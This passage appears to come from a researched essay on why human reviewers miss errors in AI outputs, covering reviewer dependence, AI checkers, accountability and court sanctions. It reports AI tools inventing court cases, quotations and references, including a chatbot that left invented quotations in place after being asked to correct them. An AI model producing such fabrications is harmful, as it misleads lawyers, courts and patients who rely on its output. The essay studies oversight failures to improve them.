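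AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps more than it has helped them with open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez hypothesizes that this may be because doctors making a diagnosis can't tell when to replace their own answers with the AI's. In one trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The hypothesis could explain this result, but the trial didn't test it.

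Arguments against the AI's answer may help reviewers more than a longer case for it. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each discussed four questions with a language model that was right on three. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. For this half, the discussion multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with 5 for the other half. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall.

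### Sources beside claims

Putting a source beside each claim should make checking easier, but there is less direct evidence for it. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians less often trusted wrong outputs or distrusted right ones when the AI showed verifiable tool use in its reasoning than when it showed reasoning alone. The experiment compared different AI systems and measured how much physicians intended to rely on them, so it can't show that visible sources would help reviewers catch more errors in the same draft.

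A source can help only if the reviewer opens it and it bears on the claim in doubt. Ziadeh and Knoche report that non-experts looking up information did not ask AI systems for more detail about sources. Even a diligent reader could repeat the mistake in the Lojban example by confirming nine harmless claims and then trusting the tenth. Links also don't help reviewers notice omissions, because a claim that the draft leaves out has no link.

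### Warnings and training

General warnings, such as Recchia and colleagues telling participants that the AI was sometimes wrong, don't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes another in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Labeling an answer "written by AI" may therefore do little, since people also follow bad advice from other people.

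Seeing an AI's errors first-hand makes people less willing to use it, but not by much. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If participants had expected the same success rates and cared only about the average payoff, they would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents, so their bids fell much less than the success rates would justify. The experiment measured willingness to use the AI, not whether people who had seen more failures would check its work better.

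A warning about a particular output could be more useful than a general one. In RSNA's press release, Dratsch suggests showing users the AI's confidence in each answer, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Confidence figures can help reviewers decide which outputs to check if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. But a reviewer who checks only the low-confidence outputs will miss the mistakes the AI made with high confidence, just as the second inspectors at Sandia never saw the parts that the first had confidently misjudged.

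Training in AI literacy doesn't fully protect doctors from an AI's errors either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the others. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

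## Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer misses too many errors, an obvious remedy is to add another. The usual argument is that if each reviewer catches 80% of errors, the first will miss 20 in every 100 and the second will catch 16 of those 20, so together they will catch 96%.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error her colleague missed as any other error. But a competent person has already missed all 20 errors that reach her, and whatever made him miss an error may make her miss it too.

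### Five levels of dependence

Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they estimate how often human mistakes will disable a plant's safety equipment. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) gives formulas for the chance that a person fails at a task when someone has already failed at a related one. For two reviewers, the formulas take N, the second reviewer's miss rate when she works alone, and give her miss rate for the errors the first reviewer let through.

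| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate for errors the first missed | The same when N = 0.2 | Pair's catch rate if each misses 20% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 96% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 95% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 94% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 88% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 80% |

The three middle formulas raise N toward 1 (certain failure) by a twentieth of the gap for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. For moderate dependence, N + (1 − N)/7 simplifies to (1 + 6N)/7. The pair's miss rate is this result times the first reviewer's miss rate. If each reviewer alone misses 20% of errors, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.314, or 6.3%, and catches about 94%.

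In this example, moderate dependence only slightly reduces the number of errors the second reviewer catches. Under high dependence, she catches 8 of the 20 remaining errors, half of the 16 the manager expected from the simple sum.

Dependence matters more when the reviewers are good. If each misses only 1% of errors, the pair misses 1 in 10,000 if they are independent and about 50 in 10,000 under high dependence. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' test missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Two such doctors would do poorly either way, catching about 56% of the faulty drafts if they were independent and 45% under high dependence.

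The figures in the table rest on judgement rather than measurement. Swain and Guttmann chose the middle levels because they gave believable answers for ordinary work in nuclear plants, and they recommend using real data wherever it exists. They had already discarded a version that put low dependence about a quarter of the way to certain failure, which would give the pair a catch rate of 92% at that level. Deciding which level applies also takes judgement, and they advise choosing the higher one when in doubt.

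Their worked examples also estimate how often a checker misses someone else's mistake. A technician tests a backup diesel generator every week and has a 1 in 100 chance of forgetting to put it back online. An inspector who looks immediately afterwards has a 1 in 10 chance of not noticing, so about one test in 1,000 leaves the generator off without anyone knowing. For a separate check later in the week, they assume the checker misses the problem 1 time in 20. These assumptions are for checking only whether the generator is online, and a draft reply to a patient can be wrong in many more ways.

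### Why two people miss the same error

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. If a client gives a tax firm a wrong but believable record of expenses, the firm can't find the mistake, so dependence is complete. If the client also prepares the return separately, the client's arithmetic slips are independent of the firm's. When someone checks her own sum by adding the column again in the same direction, the second result depends heavily on the first. Adding from the bottom up reduces the dependence, though she may still misread the same 3 as an 8. If she waits a day, her arithmetic will be practically independent of the first attempt, but she will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again.

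Whether two reviewers miss the same errors depends on the kind of error as well as on the reviewers. Two doctors who check an AI draft against the same extract from a patient's record may each catch typing errors that the other missed, but both will miss an allergy that the extract leaves out. A second reviewer with access to the full record could be more useful than one who has ten more years of experience but sees only the extract.

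Even reviewers who never meet will miss some of the same errors if some errors are harder than others. Suppose half of the errors are so obvious that everyone catches them, and each reviewer catches 60% of the rest. Each then catches 80% overall. Together they catch all of the obvious errors and 84% of the hard ones, or 92% in total, so twice as many escape as the simple sum predicts. For two equally good reviewers whose misses are otherwise unrelated:

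pair's miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors

In the example, the miss rate is 0 for half of the errors and 0.4 for the other half. The average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.04, so both reviewers miss 0.2² + 0.04 = 8% of the errors. If everyone catches the same 80% of the errors and nobody can catch the other 20%, the formula gives 20%, and ten more reviewers would not change that. In an appendix to the handbook, the statistician R. G. Easterling similarly notes that an analyst who ignores differences in staff and working conditions between plants can underestimate how often two tasks fail together.

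Shared equipment has the same effect as shared documents. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) describes an ultrasonic inspection at the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia that missed five large flaws in a weld. Workers discovered them only when machining made the weld leak. Later modelling showed that the probes sent sound into the metal at 30 degrees instead of the 40 specified in the procedure, and had limited ability to detect flaws on the inside of the pipe. A second examiner using the same probes would probably have missed the flaws too.

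Time between checks doesn't necessarily help either. In 2007, inspectors at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa found cracks in a weld, and a review of older results showed that the cracks were already there during the 1999 and 2005 inspections. The review found faults including coarse images, a procedure with vague guidance on interpreting signals, and a gel that may have clogged the sensor. If the earlier inspections shared such weaknesses, the six years between them would not have made them independent.

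### Relying on the other person

Reviewers can also become less careful when they know someone else is checking the same work. The first may let a doubtful item through because a colleague will look at it later, and the second may assume the first has already removed the errors. In factories this is called the two-inspector problem. The dependence formulas don't fully capture it, because they keep each reviewer's miss rate fixed. If having a partner lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 55%, the pair catches about 80% of errors, the same as one reviewer working alone, even if their misses are fully independent.

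Some evidence of this comes from the nuclear industry. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), written by two safety consultants who helped to review the checks at a British nuclear operator, reports that staff relied on two-person checks because they believed someone else would spot any errors. According to the paper, the checks had become habitual and involved little real appraisal of the work, and people who checked a superior's work sometimes did not raise concerns. Staff had also come to take other safety-critical checks less seriously. The paper gives no figures for how many errors got through, and it promotes the consultants' own method for improving checks.

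The second reviewer is also likely to catch a smaller share of errors than the first, even if she is just as careful, because of the prevalence effect. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the first reviewer corrects 40 of them, only 10 in 1,000 are still wrong when they reach her, a fifth of the rate the first reviewer saw.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two people to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Suppose a nurse calculates a child's dose from the child's weight. In an independent check, a second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse instead holds up the syringe and says it should contain five millilitres, the second nurse may only confirm that it does. Either check would catch an overfilled syringe, but only the independent check is likely to catch a mistake in the calculation.

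Watson and Sides found no universally accepted definition of a double-check in health care. People use the term for rereading their own work, going through it with a colleague, or having someone else examine it separately. A signature in a "second check" box doesn't show which of these happened.

Watson and Sides cite a 2012 systematic review by Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, which found too little evidence to support or refute double-checking medicines when staff give them to patients, partly because there were few good studies and what counted as a double-check varied widely. The review gives a hospital no basis for concluding that double-checks are useless, or for assuming that a second nurse will catch most of what the first missed.

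Staff on a busy ward have a practical reason to choose the weaker version. A nurse must find a free colleague, and confirming an answer takes that colleague less time than repeating the calculation. Watson and Sides recommend doing independent checks at different times and in different places, and giving the second person different sources of information. For AI drafts, a hospital could have the second doctor read the patient's message and the record before she sees the draft, and hide the first doctor's edits until she has decided. This removes the influence of the first doctor's verdict, but it doesn't make the two doctors statistically independent, since both may lack the same knowledge or rely on the same incomplete record.

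### When the reviewers disagree

A second reviewer adds false alarms as well as caught errors, and the balance depends on what the organisation does when the reviewers disagree. Suppose both reviewers are independent and perform like the Sandia inspectors.

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 85% | 35% |
| Reject if either reviewer rejects | 98% | 58% |
| Reject only if both reject | 72% | 12% |

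Both rules for pairs correspond to a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 1.42 for one reviewer, so two independent reviewers are better than one at telling good outputs from bad ones. The organisation can use this to catch more errors or to reject fewer good outputs, but the 96% figure applies only if either reviewer can stop an output.

Sending only disagreements to a third person takes less work and can resolve false alarms, but that person never sees an error that both reviewers accepted. Sandia tried re-inspecting only the parts that inspectors were unsure about, which similarly excluded any defective parts they had confidently accepted.

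### An AI as one of the two

An AI system can serve as the second reviewer. It can compare each statement in a draft with hundreds of entries in a record, even when the clinic has no doctor to spare. If the AI and a person review each output separately and either can stop it, the formulas for two reviewers apply.

More often, the AI flags possible errors and a person decides what to do about them. The pair's catch rate is then:

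catch rate = f × a + (1 − f) × s

Here f is the share of errors the AI flags, a is the share of flagged errors the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of unflagged errors she finds on her own.

Suppose a reviewer who catches 80% of errors on her own gets an AI checker that flags 80% of them. If she corrects 95% of the flagged errors and still catches 80% of the rest, the pair catches 92%. But a reviewer may search less when the AI has flagged nothing, as the British breast-screening readers did. If her catch rate for unflagged errors falls from 80% to 44%, the same proportional drop as theirs for cancers the AI missed, the pair catches 85%. If she also wrongly dismisses a fifth of the correct flags, the pair catches 73%, less than the 80% she catches alone.

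The gain also depends on whether the AI checker misses the same errors as the system that wrote the output. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar training and responsibilities, and the same assumption seems reasonable for AI models. A checker that uses the same model and the same extract from the record may misread a guideline the same way the writer did, and it can't find an allergy that the extract omits.

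Suppose that, of 100 errors in AI drafts, 50 are copying slips, 30 come from misreading a guideline and 20 come from information missing from the extract. A checker that catches 90% of the copying slips, 10% of the guideline errors and none of the errors from missing information flags 48 in total. If the hospital had tested the checker only on copying slips, it would have expected it to flag 90. A different model might catch more of the guideline errors, but catching those from missing information would still require a better source.

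### A simulation of benefit payments

One recent simulation shows how much these assumptions matter. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. A caseworker decides how much a household should receive, and in some states an experienced colleague checks the decision before payment. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay for part of the benefits themselves.

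Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared three ways to direct these checks, using real errors that state auditors had recorded. In one, a statistical model ranked cases by risk and reviewers searched the riskiest. In another, reviewers checked only discrepancies that an AI had flagged. The third combined the two: reviewers dealt with all of the flags and then searched cases without any. The AI was hypothetical, and the simulation used these assumed rates:

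- The AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the case documents, and none of the others.
- 80% of its flags point to a real error.
- Reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, at five minutes per flag.
- When reviewers search one part of a case without a flag, such as earned income, they have a 50% chance of correcting the errors there, and the search takes ten minutes.

Under these assumptions, checking the flags corrects 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the visible errors, but none of the errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as wages from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

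Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started at or above the 6% threshold. Checking AI flags alone brought 19 of them below it, risk-based searches alone brought 25, and combining the two brought 26. Where both risk-based searches and the combination succeeded, the searches alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. Checking flags alone quickly brought California below 6%, but in Massachusetts reviewers ran out of errors that the AI could detect before the state reached the threshold.

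The cost advantage comes partly from assuming that checking a flag takes half as long as a search and succeeds more often. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary searches from 50% to 80%, risk-based review cost 2.8 times as much as the combination. The range of errors the AI could detect made an even bigger difference to what it achieved alone, where it brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6%.

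In the main version of the combined approach, reviewers who check a flag don't search the rest of the case. This is one reason the District of Columbia, which needed to remove about 57% of its error dollars to meet the target, removed only 55%. A version that let reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, but usually at a higher cost.

The combination was also more sensitive to reviewers' mistakes than to the AI's. When the AI flagged 60% of errors instead of 80%, 25 jurisdictions were still below the threshold, while the same reduction in reviewers' success rate on flagged errors left 24 below it. Someone may still search a case where the AI misses an error and flags nothing else, but nobody looks again after a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag.

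Chohlas-Wood tested higher success rates for ordinary searches but not lower ones. The simulation therefore assumes that reviewers search a case just as well after the AI has found nothing wrong. If they behaved like the breast-screening readers, the 50% success rate would fall to about 27%, and the combination would correct fewer of the errors the AI had missed.

Rare errors would also make it hard to keep 80% of flags correct, just as they make most of a human reviewer's rejections wrong. An AI might meet both 80% assumptions when 5% of cases contain an error. If only 0.1% of cases contained one and the AI's rate of false flags stayed the same, only about 7% of its flags would be correct, and reviewers would soon have good reason to dismiss them.

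## What signing off achieves when errors are missed

A reviewer usually ends her check by signing the output or clicking a button to record her approval. If she missed an error, her approval can still help the person harmed by the error, who at least knows whom to ask. How much her approval helps depends on whether she could have found the error and on who bears the consequences.

### What a signature produces

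Suppose a doctor approves an AI-drafted message telling a patient to take too high a dose. Her approval shows who made the decision and leaves a record of what the hospital sent and when. It also gives the patient a way to complain and perhaps to get compensation. Because the doctor knew this beforehand, she had a reason to take care.

Now suppose the right dose depended on a kidney test that the software didn't show her and she couldn't look up. She would have had no real chance of finding the error.

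| What the signature produces | If she could have found the error | If she had no real chance |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | The patient can ask her why she approved the dose. | The patient still has a name, but she can explain little beyond what the draft told her. |
| A record | The hospital can trace the reply and see who approved it. | The hospital can still trace the reply and look for others like it. |
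| A route for complaint and compensation | The patient can complain, and can try to show that she was careless. | The patient can still complain, but a claim that depends on her carelessness will probably fail. |
| A reason to take care | Reading more closely lowers her risk of blame. | Reading more closely would have changed nothing. Only someone who can change the software or the workflow has a useful reason to take care. |

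Compensation is the least secure of these. In many legal systems, a patient who sues for negligence has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. If the doctor did all a careful doctor could have done with what she saw, the patient may need to show that the hospital was careless in setting up the review. Some laws don't require proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from defective software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

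A rough formula shows why the reason to take care disappears. If the reviewer thinks only of her own risk, an extra minute of checking is worth:

value of an extra minute = error rate × rise in catch rate × chance that an escape is traced to her × cost to her

Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong, an extra minute raises a reviewer's catch rate by 20 percentage points, 5% of missed errors are traced back to her, and each of those costs her $10,000. The extra minute is then worth $1 to her, or $10 if the penalty is ten times as high. But if the minute can't raise her catch rate, it is worth nothing to her at any penalty. Caring about patients, as most doctors do, also doesn't help them find an error they have no means of finding.

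The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI-generated if correcting them took extra work.

### Whether accountability improves detection

Signing alone seems to do little to help reviewers find errors. In Godlee and colleagues' trial, journal reviewers who had to sign their reports did not find significantly more of the planted weaknesses than those who stayed anonymous.

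Experiments with automated aids give more mixed results. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation in which students followed a target with a joystick, watched gauges and tracked their position on a map. For half of them, an automated monitor announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and for 6 others its recommendation contradicted the instruments, which the students knew were always right. On average, students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong recommendations. Students without the monitor missed an average of 0.18 of the same 6 unannounced events.

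In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a similar task to test whether accountability reduces these errors. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance to the experimenter afterwards, and varied which part they would have to justify. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Accountability for tracking or response speed did not have the same benefit. A hospital that holds doctors accountable for how fast they reply therefore has no reason to expect them to catch more errors.

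Pilots reacted differently from students. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots' performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Airline pilots already answer for every flight, so an experimenter can add little accountability. Doctors who sign their own replies probably resemble the pilots more than the students.

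Smaller studies also have conflicting results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but only among students who were not held accountable. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) found that asking people to justify how they made judgements changed neither their accuracy nor the strategies they used.

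Part of the disagreement may come from treating accountability as one thing. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define it by asking who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Changing any of these can change the effect. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and if the audience:

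- has views that they don't know
- cares about accuracy
- cares more about how they reached the judgement than about a particular result
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) tested a model that partly explains the first two conditions, on timing and on unknown views. People who have not yet taken a position tend to move towards their audience's view if they know it, because this takes little effort. If they don't know it, they try to anticipate objections. People who have already taken a position put their effort into defending it.

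A doctor who reviews drafts meets only some of these conditions. She meets one because she knows, before reading a draft, that she will have to sign it. But she probably knows that her managers bought the software to save time, so the easiest way to satisfy them is to accept the draft. If a patient complains months later, she will be defending a decision she has already made. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement, and that the forms that improve it have to be carefully designed.

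The effect on the students may also not last. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that most experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effect continues. The students also expected an interview at the end of an hour's simulation, which is a more immediate prospect than a complaint that may never come.

### Answering for results or for the method

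An organisation can hold reviewers accountable for results, such as how many errors they miss, or for following a sound method. Judging results works badly when errors are rare, even though it sounds fairer to patients. Suppose two doctors each review 10,000 drafts a year, of which 50 are wrong. One catches 60% of the errors and misses 20, and the other catches 80% and misses 10. If patients notice and report 5% of the missed errors, the weaker reviewer can expect one complaint a year and the better one can expect one every two years. In any given year, about 37% of reviewers like the first will receive no complaints by chance, as will about 61% of reviewers like the second. A manager who rewards reviewers for having no complaints will therefore often reward the weaker one.

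People can also game measures of results. Tetlock and Mellers describe how divisional managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose, shifted the timing of shipments and payments to make sure of a rise. Similarly, if a hospital rewarded doctors for the number of corrections they made, they might make many trivial ones, such as changing commas.

Experiments tend to favour holding people accountable for their method rather than the outcome. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list studies in which this led to more thorough searches for information and better-calibrated probability estimates. They argue that workplaces may not see the same benefit. In most experiments, participants didn't know which methods the evaluators approved of, so they had to think about what they could defend. Staff usually do know, and can protect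 themselves by following the approved procedure even if it is poor. For example, a doctor who is required to open each draft and tick three boxes can do so without reading any of them.

### Blame without control

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes how liability can push a reviewer towards accepting an AI's mistake. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for delaying a cancer diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right.

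Missing a cancer is worse than doing a needless biopsy, so some caution is right. But suppose the risk of a lawsuit makes her weigh a missed cancer ten times as heavily as the harm to the patient justifies. Under the cost rule for inspectors, she will demand ten times as much evidence before she overrides the AI, and she will catch fewer of its mistakes.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the wider problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which operators made mistakes while their instruments and automation made it hard to tell what was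 happening.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from research on human performance that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Such a policy can therefore make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and leave the front-line official to take the blame. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works.

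Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *Who's really in the loop?* (*Lancet*, 2026) that current rules place responsibility on individuals and obscure the role of institutions. They want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and to give communities the power to suspend harmful systems. They also point out that clinicians in many poorer countries have too many patients for constant human review to be realistic.

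But excusing the reviewer could leave nobody answerable to the patient. The doctor says she couldn't have known, the hospital relied on the doctor, and the vendor's contract requires a doctor to check every draft. Someone still has to explain the error to the patient, put it right and pay for the harm. None of the critics denies this, and they mostly argue about who it should be. In the kidney-test case, the hospital is a better candidate than the doctor because it chose the software, decided which parts of the record to show and set the number of drafts per hour. It can also act to prevent the next error.

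Moving liability to the hospital removes part of the doctor's reason to look for errors she could catch, so the hospital has to give her another, for instance by checking her work. To avoid both problems, the hospital could always answer to the patient, and the doctor could answer to the hospital only for errors that she had the time, information and authority to stop.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

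Lawyers have no such excuse when they cite a court decision that an AI invented, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the case. According to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), courts punish these lawyers under a long-standing rule that they are responsible for the accuracy of their filings, however they produced them.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. The list had more than 1,200 decisions by early April 2026. Vaquill, a legal technology company, reports that it had 2,184 after his update on 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

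Penalties have risen too. KIOS reports that in March a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. We can't conclude from the count of cases that sanctions don't work, because lawyers and litigants may be using AI far more than before, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. About 60% of the American cases involved people who represented themselves, so they had no law licence to lose. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list doesn't cover all fake citations, and nobody knows how many courts have missed.

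Three cases show what kind of checking went on before the errors reached a judge. They come from Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

| Case | Checks before filing | What got through | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
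| Illinois, sanctioned December 2025 (Mondaq) | Several partners reviewed the brief, including lead counsel. | An invented case. The other side later listed 14 places where cited cases did not support the claim. | The firm paid $50,000 and the lawyer who drafted the text $10,000. |
| *Flycatcher*, New York, sanctioned February 2026 (Greenberg Traurig) | The lawyer ran the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. | 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. | The client lost the case by default. The lawyer had to pay $38,877.59. |
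| Louisiana, sanctioned May 2026 (The Straits Times) | A law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, an AI chatbot, to correct them and filed the result unread. | Seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. | The lawyer paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course. |

The Illinois brief resembles the two-inspector problem. The partner who used ChatGPT knew colleagues would review her work, while lead counsel said he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. Each could reasonably believe someone had checked the brief, but nobody had looked up the case. The firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output meticulously, and some of its lawyers, including this partner, had published articles about the dangers of not doing so.

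She also told the court that she knew AI could hallucinate but didn't understand that it could invent case law. If she thought the error rate was zero, even a large penalty gave her no reason to check, by the formula for an extra minute of checking. Publicity about sanctions may help mostly by correcting that belief.

Ignorance is a less plausible explanation in *Flycatcher*. The lawyer filed another false citation in his reply to the court's order to explain the first ones, and yet another after a warning. The judge found that he had acted in bad faith. Her main sanction fell on his client, who lost the case and would have to pursue the lawyer separately for compensation. A lawyer's accountability to a court therefore doesn't guarantee compensation for the person harmed.

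Some courts now ask lawyers to label AI-assisted work so judges know which briefs to check. Joe Patrice, an editor at the website Above the Law, told KIOS that these labels will soon be useless because nearly every brief will need one. A more specific promise seems better. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. A lawyer who signs this knows what she has to look up, and a judge can check whether she did.

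### A refunded report

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report assessing the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had commissioned it from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to a colleague, which Rudge had never heard of even though he knew the colleague's field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

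The department published a corrected version in October. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o for part of the work, but did not attribute the false references to the tool. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's own reading before publication removed the false references, but accountability worked fairly well. The firm's name was on the report, and the client could demand a correction and money without first finding out which employee had missed the errors. A firm is easier to hold accountable than an individual employee, who can say that someone else at the firm did the checking.

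The refund went to the department, which had paid for the report, so it covered only part of the harm an error like this can do. A jobseeker who lost income because officials relied on a false statement in such a report would have no contract with the consultants and would need another way to complain.

### Certified medicines and aircraft records

Medicine makers in the EU rely on a signature from someone who doesn't inspect each item. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who normally needs a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related science and at least two years of practical experience. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the manufacturer made and checked the batch in line with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation.

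She cannot test every tablet, because measuring how much drug a tablet contains usually destroys it. Instead, Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice requires her to make sure, among other things, that the materials came from approved sources, that the production and testing methods are still valid, and that someone has investigated anything that went wrong with the batch. She can delegate these tasks and rely on the company's quality system, but she needs continuing assurance that this reliance is justified.

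A Qualified Person's certificate is a claim about the process and the evidence for a particular batch. She can refuse to give it, and the manufacturer can't sell the batch without it. Member states can suspend her during proceedings for neglecting her duties, which gives her a personal reason to refuse to certify a bad batch.

A Qualified Person's certificate for a drug batch can't cover faults that nobody thought to test for. In 2018, European regulators recalled many batches of the blood pressure drug valsartan because the active ingredient from a Chinese manufacturer was found to contain NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The manufacturer had changed its production process years earlier, and routine tests did not cover NDMA. A Qualified Person who certified one of these batches had little chance of detecting it. But the batch records still let companies trace and withdraw the packs that contained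 the ingredient. Of the benefits of signing off, this traceability holds up best when an error is missed.

An organisation might want to release AI drafts in the same way, with an expert certifying the system and a sample of its outputs. This would work less well for drafts than for tablets. The tablets in a batch all come from the same recipe and run, so a few of them reveal a lot about the rest, but AI drafts differ from patient to patient. A sample can show that about 1% of drafts are wrong, but not whether the next patient's draft is one of them. The expert would therefore have to certify an error rate, and someone would have to decide that this rate is acceptable.

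A signature is misleading when the inspection it records never happened. In 2024, Scott Stocker, the head of Boeing's 787 programme, told staff in an email that several people had skipped a required test of the electrical bonding and grounding where the wings join the fuselage, but had recorded it as complete. An employee had noticed this and reported it. The US Federal Aviation Administration began investigating whether Boeing had completed the inspections and whether employees had falsified records. Boeing said there was no immediate risk to flight safety, but it had to go back and inspect aircraft still in production.

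A Qualified Person doesn't claim to have examined each tablet, so nobody who understands her certificate will skip a test because of it, but someone who reads a completed inspection record for an aircraft can reasonably skip the inspection. Many AI review logs don't specify what the doctor checked. A hospital could make them clearer by asking doctors to confirm a specific check, such as comparing the dose against the medication list. Doctors could still confirm without checking, as the Boeing workers did, but they would then be making a false statement rather than just a vague one.

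### What the law asks of a reviewer

A law can require a person to be present, to have certain abilities and powers, or to catch errors. The rules below mostly require the first two but not the third.

| Rule | What it requires | Minimum catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems that people can effectively oversee, and overseers with competence, training, authority and support | None |
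| GDPR, Article 22 | Safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing | None |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | Safeguards for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | None |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director's individual review and independent judgement before certain insurance denials | None |

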